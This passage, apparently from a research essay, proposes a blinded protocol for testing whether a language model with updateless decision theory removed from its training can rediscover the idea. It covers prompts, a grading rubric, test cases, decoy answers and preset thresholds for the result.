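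*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that a model judge overrated poor critiques more often when a model had written them. This bias matters even more in a rediscovery test, where every answer comes from a model. Among critiques that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower, Qwen 3.6-27B gave a score of at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written ones but only 10% of the human-written ones. The sample was only 100 critiques, and the dataset's creators had chosen the model-written ones partly for their ability to mislead model judges. After fine-tuning on expert ratings, the judge gave none of the 100 a score that high. A judge trained this way could help with grading, but the expert ratings it learned from also contain human errors.

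One such error is reading too much into a vague text. Someone who knows updateless decision theory might see the theory in the sentence "A wise agent thinks about what kind of agent it is", though Gauthier or a self-help author could also have written that sentence. Cooper and colleagues found that a critique sometimes hinted at an obvious good objection without quite making it, and raters then disagreed about how much credit it deserved. Models occasionally made a correct point and then showed that they had not understood it.

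Requiring details makes this error less likely, since a grader cannot easily read a complete formula into a remark about wisdom. A stricter check is to give the answer to a philosopher who has never heard of updateless decision theory and doesn't know what the testers hope to find, then ask what the answer's rule recommends in new cases. If the answer contains the theory, the philosopher's conclusions should match the theory's.

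A model may also propose a different theory that is just as good. It might defend a version of McClennen's resolute choice, or argue that the agent should refuse to pay and explain why the loss in expected value before the toss does not matter. This would be a failure to rediscover updateless decision theory, but not the failure at philosophy that Dai worries about. Graders can score the quality of the argument separately, using criteria like those of Cooper and colleagues.

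### A test for updateless decision theory

The following protocol combines these safeguards. The thresholds are illustrative, and testers would publish their own before running the test. They start with a strong model, called the original, and an altered model. They have removed every statement of the theory from the altered model, along with as many later traces as they can find, but kept the older work that Dai could draw on. Neither model may search the web.

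Both models answer five prompts in fresh conversations, so that an answer to one cannot help with the next:

1. Other agents can read or copy an AI's program. What general rule should the AI use to make decisions, and why are existing theories inadequate?
2. The same question, with Newcomb's problem and the absent-minded driver as examples.
3. The same question and examples, with counterfactual mugging added. The prompt does not say whether to pay.
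4. The third prompt, with the hint to consider what the agent would have wanted before the coin toss.
5. A full statement of the updateless rule, with new cases to which the model must apply it.

The third prompt is the main test because it gives the model roughly the puzzles that Dai had. Success on the first two would be more impressive. The fourth gives away so much that success would mostly show the model can complete an argument. The fifth checks whether the model can still understand the theory. Each model answers the main prompt 100 times, using at most 300 words per answer, and must state a rule that applies to any decision problem, not just those in the prompt.

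Three decision theorists grade the answers. For its ethics benchmark, Scale Labs had 53 moral philosophy experts help write a detailed rubric for each scenario, and a rediscovery test needs one written for its target idea. To pass, an answer must meet all of these criteria:

- It ranks the agent's options by the probabilities the agent had before its observation.
- It tells the agent to follow this ranking even when the observation shows that another act would now turn out better.
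- It does not require the agent to have made a plan, promise or commitment beforehand.
- It gives a reason for the rule that would apply outside the examples in the prompt.

An answer does not have to rank complete policies, since Dai's 2009 post did not, but graders record separately whether each answer does. They also note any rival theory they consider a serious contribution.

Three other philosophers, who do not know the theory, then apply the rule from each passing answer to four new cases. They see only the rule, not the model's verdicts.

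| Case | Updateless verdict | Mistake it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| The agent first hears of the counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed tails | Pay | The rule depends on an earlier plan |
| The coin in the mugging has only a 0.5% chance of heads | Refuse | The rule always recommends paying |
| A doctor can treat a patient after seeing a reliable test result | Treat only if the test is positive | The rule ignores evidence altogether |
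| Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the agent sees the million | Leave the $1,000 | The rule lets the agent re-rank its policies after looking |

In the second case, the expected value of paying, calculated before the toss, is 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50, so even an updateless agent refuses. In the fourth case, the predictor puts the million in the first box only if she expects the agent to see it and still leave the $1,000. An answer counts as a success if at least two of the three graders pass it and at least two of the three readers reach all four verdicts by applying its rule.

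The graders must not know which model wrote an answer, so the testers mix the altered model's 100 answers with 100 from the original model and 100 decoys. The original model also writes the decoys, because Cooper and colleagues found that raters could often tell when a model had written a text. The decoys include good statements of resolute choice and vague essays about being trustworthy. Cooper and colleagues report that rating a short critique takes 5 to 15 minutes. At that rate, 300 answers would take each grader 25 to 75 hours. If more than two decoys count as successes, the testers must tighten the criteria and start again with new graders.

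The testers fix the possible results for the main prompt in advance:

- **Rediscovery:** The altered model succeeds at least 10 times in 100, and the controls for leakage can explain no more than two of those successes.
- **Failure to rediscover:** The altered model succeeds at most four times, while the original succeeds at least 80 times. The altered model also solves unrelated new problems at least 90% as often as the original, and applies the theory correctly when the fifth prompt states it.
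- **No verdict:** Anything else happens.

If graders and readers wrongly passed 2% of answers, a model that never found the theory would score five or more about 5% of the time, and would almost never reach ten. A model with a true success rate of 10% would score four or fewer only about 2% of the time. The original model's 80 successes show that the prompt gets a model to state the theory when it knows it. If the original model mostly talks about something else, the altered model's failure to state the theory doesn't show whether it knows the theory.

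All 100 attempts use the same altered model, so they share any traces of the idea that the removal missed. The testers should therefore repeat the whole procedure with a second model altered by a different method, such as filtering if the first used unlearning. Reusing the same filter or forget set would mostly leave the same traces.
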